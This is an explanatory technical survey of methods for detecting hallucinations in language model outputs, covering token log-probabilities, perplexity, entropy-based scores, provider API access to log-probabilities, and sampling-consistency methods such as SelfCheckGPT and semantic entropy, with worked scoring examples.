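# Detecting hallucinations in language model outputs from token probabilities, consistency and other output signals

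## Hallucination, token probabilities and how a detector is scored

A hallucination is language model output that is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. Large language models write hallucinations as fluently as correct passages, so readers often can't tell them apart by style. Hallucination detection means finding them after the model has answered. Some detectors look up evidence in outside documents, and others use the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A third group, which needs fewer resources, uses only the model's output: the text, the probabilities returned with it, and how closely repeated answers agree.

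The two halves of the definition require different checks. A factual error contradicts the world, as when a model says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1925 instead of 1889. An unfaithful statement departs from a source. If a news report gives 50 job losses and the model's summary gives 500, the summary is unfaithful, whatever the true number. A summary can have one fault without the other. It may add the correct name of the firm's chief executive, which is true but unsupported if the name isn't in the report, or it may faithfully repeat a mistake the report made.

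Researchers differ on which errors count as hallucinations. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of six detection methods on four small models, adds a third kind, "instruction hallucination", for answers that ignore a required format or length. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) counts any output unfaithful to its task, including errors of reasoning. In one of its examples, a user lists a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes and asks how many fruits there are. The correct answer is 9, but the model includes the carrot and also adds wrongly, getting 11 instead of 10. Under the definition above, this answer is also a hallucination because it is false, but a true answer in the wrong format is not.

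### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked.

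Providers usually return the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google tutorial (Dong, 2025), gives the example of a model classifying a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The token "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (about 97.9%), "Positive" has −4.8219 (about 0.8%), and "Negative" has −5.6293 (about 0.4%).

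Logarithms also make whole answers easier to handle. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

log p(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log p(token T | prompt, tokens 1 to T−1)

Dong reads a log-probability near 0 as high confidence. That confidence applies to one token in a particular wording, given the preceding text, and does not mean that the resulting statement is probably true. A model can assign 99% probability to the next word of a popular misconception. It can also assign a low probability to each candidate word when a dozen correct phrasings are possible. Detectors that use log-probabilities depend on confidence in the token and confidence in the statement rising and falling together often enough to be useful.

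Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more, so a provider that returns probabilities normally returns only the top k, the k most probable candidates at each position. When k is 20, this leaves out little of the total probability. Shapiro and colleagues found that across 12 models, the most probable token held 57–65% of the total, the top five 88–98%, and the top 20 between 95% and 99.7%.

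Token probabilities can also be computed after a text is written. In teacher forcing, a researcher feeds the finished text through a model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Shapiro and colleagues obtained their data this way, running labelled answers from existing datasets through models with public weights, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The resulting probabilities measure how likely the text is under the scoring model, which may be different from the model that wrote it.

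### What providers expose

How much of this a detector can use depends on its access to the model. With text only, it can examine the wording of an answer or ask the question again and compare the answers. With log-probabilities as well, it can use the model's uncertainty at each token. With full access to the internals, it can also read activations and attention patterns, which in practice requires running the model on one's own machines. Many researchers call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but usage varies. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for any commercial interface, including one that returns log-probabilities.

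OpenAI provides log-probabilities for some models but not others. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main programming interface, lists them as an optional addition to each output message, with an array of likely alternatives for every token. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Java library, gives the number of alternatives as 20. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless they set reasoning effort, which governs how much working the model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but the strongest GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not, so they do not offer log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra. Its 17 November entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention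 log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether those two models support them.

Actual behaviour has not always matched the documented limit. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user tested several models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any request of two or more. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 worked with 20 candidates but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 in their experiments and received only one. A single candidate gives very little information about how probability spreads over the alternatives.

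Google has reduced access to token log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. In July 2025 Dong announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, with between 1 and 20 alternatives per token, and demonstrated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that the two newer models returned none while 2.5 Flash still did. A reply in the thread states that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. In a second thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests to two Gemini 3 previews had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model did not support the feature. Forum posts are weaker evidence than product documentation, but the two threads agree. Neither covers Gemini 4.

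One way to use Anthropic's models is through a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability parameters as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as "Always empty", so developers can't get token probabilities through this layer. The layer also returns exactly one answer per request, so a developer who wants to compare several answers has to send several requests.

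Shapiro and colleagues say that most modern interfaces return top-k log-probabilities. At the end of 2026, that holds for models that people run themselves and for some of the cheaper or older hosted models, but much less for the leading commercial ones. A developer checking an answer from GPT-6 Astra has only the text and the option of asking again. Teacher forcing is a partial workaround, since anyone can run the finished answer through an open model, but this gives the open model's probabilities rather than those of the model that wrote the answer.

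### Building a detector

A detector uses a set of features. An output-level feature is a number computed from the generated text or from the probabilities returned with it, such as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. A fixed rule or a trained classifier converts one or more features into a score, which should be higher when a hallucination is more likely. The detector flags every answer that scores above a threshold and passes the rest.

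The developer also needs labels recording which answers were hallucinated, both to train a classifier and to measure any detector's accuracy. Pawar and colleagues include scores that require no training on labels, but they found that the thresholds for these scores still needed careful calibration.

A classifier must be tested on answers it was not trained on. Pawar and colleagues divide each dataset into five parts, train the detector on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. Shapiro and colleagues set a harder test for their detector. They train on four kinds of task, including summarisation and question answering, and test on ten, including mathematics and code. The six new kinds were not entirely held out, because they chose the threshold and other settings on a validation pool that covered all ten, though for those six the pool used different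 source datasets from the test.

Labels usually come from human annotators, a program, or a second language model. Annotators read each answer and mark what is false or unsupported. A program compares the answer with a reference answer and labels it hallucinated when too few words overlap. A second language model, called the judge, checks the answer against a reference answer or a source document. Some datasets combine these methods. CriticBench, the source of Shapiro and colleagues' reasoning tasks, uses fixed rules and GPT-4 as judge, and humans settle the disagreements.

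### Scoring a detector

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. One can compute AUROC by hand by listing every pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, then finding the fraction in which the hallucinated answer scores higher, again counting ties as half.

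Suppose a detector scores ten answers by their average token log-probability. The five correct answers score −0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9, and the five hallucinated ones score −0.3, −0.5, −0.7, −0.8 and −1.2. Matching each correct answer with each hallucinated one gives 25 pairs.

| Hallucinated answer's score | Correct answers with a lower score | Correct answers with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
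| −0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 18 |

The hallucinated answer has the higher score in 7 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.28. That is well below chance, but the scores still carry information. They rank the answers in reverse because a high average log-probability means confidence, and the hallucinated answers in this sample tend to have less of it. Negating every average reverses all 25 comparisons, so the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 18 pairs and the AUROC becomes 0.72. In general, negating a score changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A.

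Inverted scores occur in practice. Cherif tested six methods on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that three gave slightly higher hallucination scores to correct answers, so he reversed their scores before reporting results. One of these was semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. Even after the reversal, its AUROC was only 0.307 for one model on the science questions, so the direction that suited the method overall was wrong for that model and subject. Choosing the direction after seeing the test labels guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5, so the choice should be made on separate data.

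AUROC can also be computed only when a set contains both hallucinated and correct answers. Pawar and colleagues could not compute it for Llama 3.3 70B on one set of long questions, because every labelled answer was a hallucination. In *HalluScan*, it is undefined for 18 of the 72 combinations of method, model and subject. All 18 involve commonsense questions, on which three of the four models gave no hallucinated answers. AUROC means little when either group is very small. Cherif reports 0.932 for one method on commonsense questions, but only five of the answers were hallucinated, so each one appears in a fifth of all the pairs of hallucinated and correct answers.

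AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Its false-positive rate is the share of correct answers it flags at that threshold. If the detector in the example flags every answer with an average log-probability below −0.65, it catches three of the five hallucinated answers and flags one of the five correct ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Pawar and colleagues report how many hallucinations each method catches at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%, because every false alarm takes up a human reviewer's time.

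Another common measure, macro-F1, is based on precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct answers. In the example, the two F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.73, so macro-F1 is 0.70. Shapiro and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because the share of hallucinated answers in their tasks ranges from under half to about 95%. At 95%, a detector that flags everything is right 95% of the time, but its F1 for correct answers is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.49.

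## Features from the token probabilities of one answer

When a provider returns log-probabilities, it gives one for each token in the answer, and a detector has to combine them into a single score. The simplest scores are the average and the most extreme value. These features don't require a second answer or labels, and they take almost no time to compute. They differ mainly in how they treat a long answer that contains one low-probability word.

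### Log-probability and perplexity

Let p(t) be the probability the model gave to token t of an answer with T tokens. Three common features use nothing else:

- Mean log-probability = [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(T)] / T
- Minimum log-probability = the lowest of ln p(1), ln p(2), …, ln p(T)
- Perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

Perplexity is 1 when every token had probability 1, and it rises as the mean log-probability falls. If every token had probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Because perplexity depends only on the mean log-probability, the two features rank answers in the same order of suspicion and have the same AUROC, so a detector gains no information from using both.

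Suppose someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model replies "It opened in 1925", with each word as one token. The four probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.30, with the lowest on the wrong year. A longer version of the answer adds "on the Champ de Mars in Paris near the Seine", and each of these ten extra words has a probability of 0.99. The last column of the table is for a different 14-token answer, whose tokens each have a probability of 0.90.

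| Feature | Four tokens | With ten more tokens at 0.99 | Fourteen tokens at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Minimum log-probability | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.11 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The ten extra words lower the perplexity from 1.41 to 1.11, although the year is as doubtful as before. The year contributes 1.20 of the total negative log-probability of 1.47, but the average is now taken over 14 words instead of 4. The longer answer has the same perplexity as one with slight uncertainty at every word and no weak point, so only the minimum token probability distinguishes them.

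Real answers often look like the middle column. Most tokens in a sentence supply grammar or repeat information from the question, so a model can predict them easily. A date or a name may take up two tokens out of fifty, so an average over the answer mostly measures how predictable the phrasing is. The minimum, by contrast, can depend on a single unusual but harmless word, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

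### Entropy and the margin

The probability of the chosen token does not show how the model divided the rest among the alternatives. Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at one position:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A simpler feature is the margin, the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. A margin near zero means the two are almost tied.

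Two versions of the Eiffel Tower answer show how these features can disagree. In the first, the model gives 0.30 to 1925, 0.28 to 1889, and 0.22, 0.12 and 0.08 to three other years. In the second, it gives 0.69 to 1889, 0.30 to 1925 and 0.01 to a third year. The chosen token is 1925 in both versions, with a log-probability of −1.20, but the entropy is 1.51 nats in the first and 0.66 in the second, and the margin is 0.02 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Entropy and margin don't depend on which token is chosen, so in the second version they don't reflect that random sampling picked the less likely year. The second version can't occur under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

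Full entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so detectors that rely on a provider's interface use top-k entropy. One variant sums the terms for only the k returned candidates, while another first rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. For the first version above with k = 3, these give 1.05 and 1.09 nats, both well below the full entropy of 1.51. With k = 1, the rescaled entropy is zero at every position and the margin can't be computed. Pawar and colleagues received only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4, which rules out both features but leaves the log-probability of the returned token.

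Entropy, like log-probability, gives one value per token, so a detector can again use either the average or an extreme. *HD-NDEs* (2025), which compares detectors at the sentence level, uses the average and maximum of both negative log-probability and entropy as baselines.

### Entropy Production Rate

Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) introduced the Entropy Production Rate (EPR) in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. EPR is the average top-k entropy over all the tokens of an answer. They use the variant of top-k entropy without rescaling, measured in bits. EPR needs labels only to choose a threshold.

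Cutting off the lower-ranked candidates costs little at most positions. On 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a model with 24 billion parameters, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. Moslonka and colleagues also give an upper limit on the missing entropy. Their software sampled only from the top 50 candidates, so the loss is greatest when the leftover probability Q falls evenly on the 50 − k candidates that the detector cannot see:

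largest missing entropy = Q × [log₂(50 − k) − log₂ Q]

With k = 10, this is about 0.002 bits when Q = 0.0001 and 0.48 bits when Q = 0.05. The estimate is thus least reliable where the model spreads its probability widely, and those positions matter most for detecting hallucinations.

When Moslonka and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 for one model, AUROC changed by less than 0.01. They report that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, return log-probabilities computed at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the software used to pick the token. A lower setting therefore changes which words appear in the answer but not how their probabilities are computed.

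Plain entropy gives every rank the same weight. Each candidate contributes −p log₂ p, so a tenth-ranked candidate with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.01 bits, even if an unusually strong tenth candidate is a good sign of trouble. The weighted version, WEPR, learns from labelled answers how much each rank should count. If s(k, t) is the contribution of the candidate ranked k at token t, then

WEPR = β₀ + Σ βₖ × [average of s(k, t) over the answer] + Σ γₖ × [maximum of s(k, t) over the answer]

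where both sums run over the ranks. The averages keep the overall level of uncertainty, and the maxima keep a single spike that an average would flatten. Each rank has its own maximum, so the maxima for different ranks can come from different tokens. With 15 candidates there are 31 weights, few enough for logistic regression to fit on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers.

The language model Gemma-3-12b-it labeled the answers by comparing each one with the reference answer and marking mismatches as hallucinations. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. Moslonka and colleagues trained the weights only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then applied them unchanged to two other tasks.

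| Model | TriviaQA, EPR | TriviaQA, WEPR | WebQuestions, EPR | WebQuestions, WEPR | Missing pages, EPR | Missing pages, WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.810 | 0.828 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.818 |

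The weights raise AUROC in all twelve comparisons. The average gain is about 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, so the weights are partly specific to the training questions. Both scores also have a much lower AUROC on WebQuestions, where the best is 0.732.

The high figures in the last two columns measure how well entropy reveals missing information, which is a cause of hallucination, and not how well it finds false statements. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about one 81-page financial report and had each model answer with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to identify the answers given without the pages, but an answer can be wrong even when the model has them.

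For Falcon-3-10B on TriviaQA, AUROC stopped improving once the detector had 8 to 10 candidates per token. All four models are of moderate size and the answers were short, so the results are weak evidence about long documents.

### Calibrated Entropy Score

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which also uses both the mean and the maximum token entropy of an answer but needs no learned weights. CES compares these two values with the token entropies in correct answers.

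The method first needs a set of answers that a judge has labelled correct. It pools all their token entropies and computes, for any value x, the share F(x) of tokens with an entropy of x or less. This is the reference distribution. For a new answer, the detector takes the mean entropy and the maximum entropy, looks up both in the reference distribution, and combines them with a geometric mean:

CES = √[F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)]

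Suppose 80% of tokens in correct answers have an entropy at or below the new answer's mean, and 98% have one at or below its maximum. The score is √(0.80 × 0.98) = 0.89. A second answer with the same mean but a lower maximum, at the 86th percentile, scores 0.83. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of a hallucination. It is also not a p-value, because the mean entropy of many tokens varies much less than the entropies of single tokens in the reference distribution. A developer still has to choose a threshold for flagging answers.

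Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with about 500 answers for most of the 80 model-dataset pairs. Six models were open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four were OpenAI models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families. The datasets covered trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school arithmetic. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled the incorrect ones as hallucinated.

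#### Does the shape of the distribution matter?

The argument for using more than the average is that correct and hallucinated answers differ in the shape of their entropy distributions. For each of the 80 combinations, Villani and colleagues pooled the token entropies of each kind of answer and compared the two pools with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The difference was significant in 72 combinations but usually small. The median gap was 0.10, as when 80% of tokens in correct answers and 70% in hallucinated ones fall below the same entropy. When the researchers subtracted the means to remove any difference in average level and repeated the test, the result was significant in all 80.

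Oddly, removing the difference in averages produced more significant results, probably because entropy can't fall below zero and many tokens sit very close to it. Suppose 60% of tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, and the averages are 0.2 for correct answers and 0.3 for hallucinated ones. After the subtraction, those tokens lie near −0.2 in one group and −0.3 in the other. The test then measures a gap of at least 0.6 between curves that may have been close together before. The result does rule out a plain shift of the whole curve, but it is poor evidence that the shape helps a detector.

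The detection results suggest that it helps very little. The median AUROC over the 80 combinations was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for perplexity. In paired comparisons on the same answers, the gain was 0.007, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. CES had the best AUROC among the single-answer methods in 43 combinations, perplexity in 18 and answer length alone in 11. Villani and colleagues also compared 44 ways of combining summary statistics on the same 80 combinations, and the CES formula ranked first. Some of its small advantage could come from selecting the formula on the test data.

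Average entropy also has a median AUROC of 0.652, but this may not be a separate result, because its AUROC matches perplexity's to three decimals in all 80 combinations. The formulas differ, since perplexity uses only the chosen tokens, so the two features should rarely rank 500 answers identically. The code probably computed the same quantity for both.

The choice of answers used to build the reference distribution made almost no difference to accuracy. Villani and colleagues built it from the same answers they used to measure accuracy, which would normally inflate the result. But the median was 0.653 whether the distribution came from correct answers only, from all answers, or from a mix in which hallucinated answers supplied half of the tokens. They present this as robustness to bad labels, and it is convenient for developers who have no labels. It also means that the score depends almost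 entirely on the mean and maximum, and hardly at all on what correct answers look like.

Accuracy varied far more between tasks than between formulas. CES did no better than guessing (0.499) for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but scored 0.792 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. Its median score was 0.669 on the OpenAI models and 0.642 on the open ones. The OpenAI models' median was higher by 0.10 on biomedical questions and by 0.12 on Natural Questions, but lower on SVAMP and TriviaQA.

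#### The independence assumption

CES's error rates provably shrink exponentially as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that an answer's token entropies are drawn independently, from one distribution if the answer is correct and another if it is hallucinated. In real text each token is influenced by those before it, so how well the proof applies depends on how far the entropies are from independent.

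Villani and colleagues computed the correlation between each token's entropy and the next token's in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was 0.061, and 80.5% of the answers fell within the range expected if the entropies were independent. But that range is ±1.96/√n for an answer of n tokens, which is wide for short answers (±0.65 for nine tokens). The median answer length in these datasets is between 4 and 15 tokens, so many answers would fall within the range even if their token entropies depended substantially on each other.

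Answer length also limits what the guarantee is worth. For a correct answer of m tokens, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp[−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²]

where μ₀ is the mean token entropy in correct answers, μ is a cutoff above it that sets the threshold, and d is the number of candidate tokens. Take a cutoff half a nat above the mean and a vocabulary of 128,000. At ten tokens the formula allows a false-alarm rate of up to 96%, and at 1,000 tokens up to 3%. If the detector sees only the top 20 candidates, the limit at ten tokens is 57%.

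To check the theory, Villani and colleagues built artificial answers by drawing token entropies at random from the two pools. Error rates were around 30–40% for ten-token answers and below 0.1% for 1,000-token answers. Because the draws were independent, the experiment confirms the algebra but does not show that a real 1,000-token answer would behave the same way. A long answer may also contain one false sentence among forty true ones, in which case most of its tokens do not come from a "hallucinated" distribution.

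### The first token of a hallucinated span

The signal is concentrated at the start of a false passage. Snel and Oh (2025) showed this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on source material. Its annotations mark the exact spans of text that contradict the source or lack support in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for responses by four open models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They then measured how well each signal separates the first token of a span from ordinary tokens, and repeated this for the second token, the third and so on.

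Entropy and perplexity detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC close to 0.8 on all four models. For later tokens in the span, every signal's AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so the signals barely distinguished most hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

This happens because each token's probability is conditional on the text so far, including any mistake already in it. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Robert the Bruce as the Scottish hero made guardian of Scotland in 1297. The right answer is William Wallace. "William" and perhaps other names are plausible alternatives to "Robert", but after "Robert the", the word "Bruce" has a high probability because it completes a familiar name, regardless of who became guardian.

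This is another reason to distrust averages. If one token in seven carries most of the signal, averaging over the span dilutes it, and averaging over the whole answer dilutes it further. Maximum entropy and minimum log-probability preserve the signal, and models that take the whole probability sequence as input can too. The finding also conflicts with the proof behind CES, which assumes that all tokens in a hallucinated answer are drawn from the same distribution.

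*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern. Across 1,136 hallucinated spans of at least three tokens, average entropy rose from 1.18 just before the span to 1.66 at its first token. Snel and Oh also computed AUROC within each response. The average again favoured the first token, but the values varied widely, so a detector that looks for a jump in entropy will find one in only some responses.

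A detector does not know where a hallucinated span begins, but in a short factual answer the first meaningful word is a good guess. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, build a score on that word alone. They skip spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable candidates for the next token, rescale them to sum to 1 and compute

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

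The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model judged each answer against a list of accepted ones. The mean AUROC was 0.875 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and 0.764 on TriviaQA. The tested models returned 100 candidates per token, but OpenAI and Google document a maximum of 20.

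The choice of token seems to matter a lot. Two years earlier, Snyder and colleagues had trained small neural networks on the probabilities at the first generated token, counting an answer as hallucinated if it did not contain the reference answer. The AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.72, and the differences in entropy were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. But the first token was a line break in nearly all their responses, so it is surprising that the probabilities there predicted errors at all. Gabriel and Wang measured uncertainty at the point where the model generates a name, which probably explains part of their better results, although they also used newer models.

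### Doubt about facts and choice of wording

High entropy at a token means the model gave similar probabilities to several continuations. These may be different facts or different ways of stating one fact. Suppose a model always gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, but is equally likely to begin its answer with "It", "The", "In" or "1889". The entropy at the first token is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the same as if four different years were equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes entropy over wording from uncertainty about meaning.

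For whole answers, the distinction has an exact form. If each text has one meaning, then

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text given meaning)

The first term on the right is uncertainty about what to assert, and the second is uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model gives one year all the probability but has four equally likely phrasings, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.39. With four equally likely years and one phrasing, the values are swapped. The left-hand side equals the sum of an answer's token entropies, averaged over many sampled answers. Features from a single answer therefore estimate the total but don't show how much of it comes from each term.

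Moslonka and colleagues found that their scores sometimes raised false alarms by flagging uncertainty over style or sentence structure, especially at the beginning of an answer, where many openings are possible. Errors can also go undetected. When a model has only one likely continuation and it is false, no entropy feature can flag the error.

Writing style also affects comparisons between models. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, hallucinated tokens had an average entropy 0.295 higher than correct ones when the two came from different models. The difference was 0.090 when both came from the same model, so more than two-thirds of the larger difference came from how the models write.

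A detector can reduce the problem by skipping formatting tokens, as Gabriel and Wang do, or by learning which ranks to ignore. Neither method can determine whether "Holland" and "the Netherlands" are different answers or the same one, which requires several complete answers and a way to judge which of them mean the same thing.

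## Features from asking the model again

A detector can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the sampled answers differ. A model tends to repeat a fact it learned well, perhaps in other words, and to give different answers when it didn't learn the fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a model that can assign "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible, so the model is likely to pick a different one on each run.

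The chance that two answers agree depends on the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. If a model assigns 95% probability to one year and 5% to another, two independent answers match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. With five equally likely years, they match 20% of the time. Comparing complete answers measures the model's uncertainty about the fact without log-probabilities, so it works with models that return only text.

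### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks an answer sentence by sentence. Manakul and colleagues generated a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more answers at temperature 1. They compared each sentence of the main answer with the other 20 in five ways, three of which did best.

The method that needs the least computation compares words. It pools the samples with the main answer, counts how often each token appears, and scores a sentence by its rarest token. Suppose the main answer is "It opened in 1925" and all 21 answers have four words, 84 in total. If 1925 appears only in the main answer, its share is 1/84 and the score is −ln(1/84) = 4.43. If it appears in all 21, its share is 1/4 and the score is 1.39. *SelfCheck-Eval* also counts words with similar meanings, so "doctor" in a sample can support "physician" in the answer. This risks matching different years or months, because their word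 embeddings, the lists of numbers used to compare words, can also be close together.

A second check uses an entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sample, it produces a raw score z for contradiction and one for entailment, and SelfCheckGPT converts them into a probability:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_contradiction) / [exp(z_contradiction) + exp(z_entailment)]

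The third check asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples. If the model answers "no" for 15 of 20 samples and "yes" for the other five, the sentence scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The first two columns of figures below give the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score the share of sentences that are of the type being detected. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and the annotators' average.

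| Signal | Finding false sentences (guessing: 73.0) | Finding accurate sentences (guessing: 27.0) | Correlation over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Minimum log-probability | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since few current models make errors in three-quarters of their sentences. Manakul and colleagues also tested whether another model's log-probabilities could replace the original model's when those were unavailable. When they ran the passages through LLaMA-30B, the correlation for mean log-probability fell from 0.57 to 0.22, and the correlation for the minimum changed sign, to −0.23. At least for these models, asking the original model again worked much better than using another model's probabilities.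 The prompting check improved further when it used the person's real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples, with the correlation rising from 0.78 to 0.86.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *BEACON* (2026), approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of at most 0.579. Cherif measured self-consistency as the overlap between the sets of claims in five answers and got an AUROC of 0.638 on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

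### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. This estimates H(meaning), the part of the total entropy that comes from uncertainty about what to assert rather than how to phrase it.

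The grouping uses two-way entailment, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other, although "Paris" implies nothing without the question. "It opened on 31 March 1889" implies "It opened in 1889", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. The algorithm takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

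If a share P(c) of the answers falls into group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups

Suppose a model answers the Eiffel Tower question ten times. Six answers give 1889, three give 1887 and one gives 1925. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers give the same year, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 whether the year is right or wrong. If all ten give different years, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

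The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. In the example, users who received 1889 and users who received 1925 would get the same score of 0.90. SelfCheckGPT would score the two answers differently, because most of the samples support the first and contradict the second.

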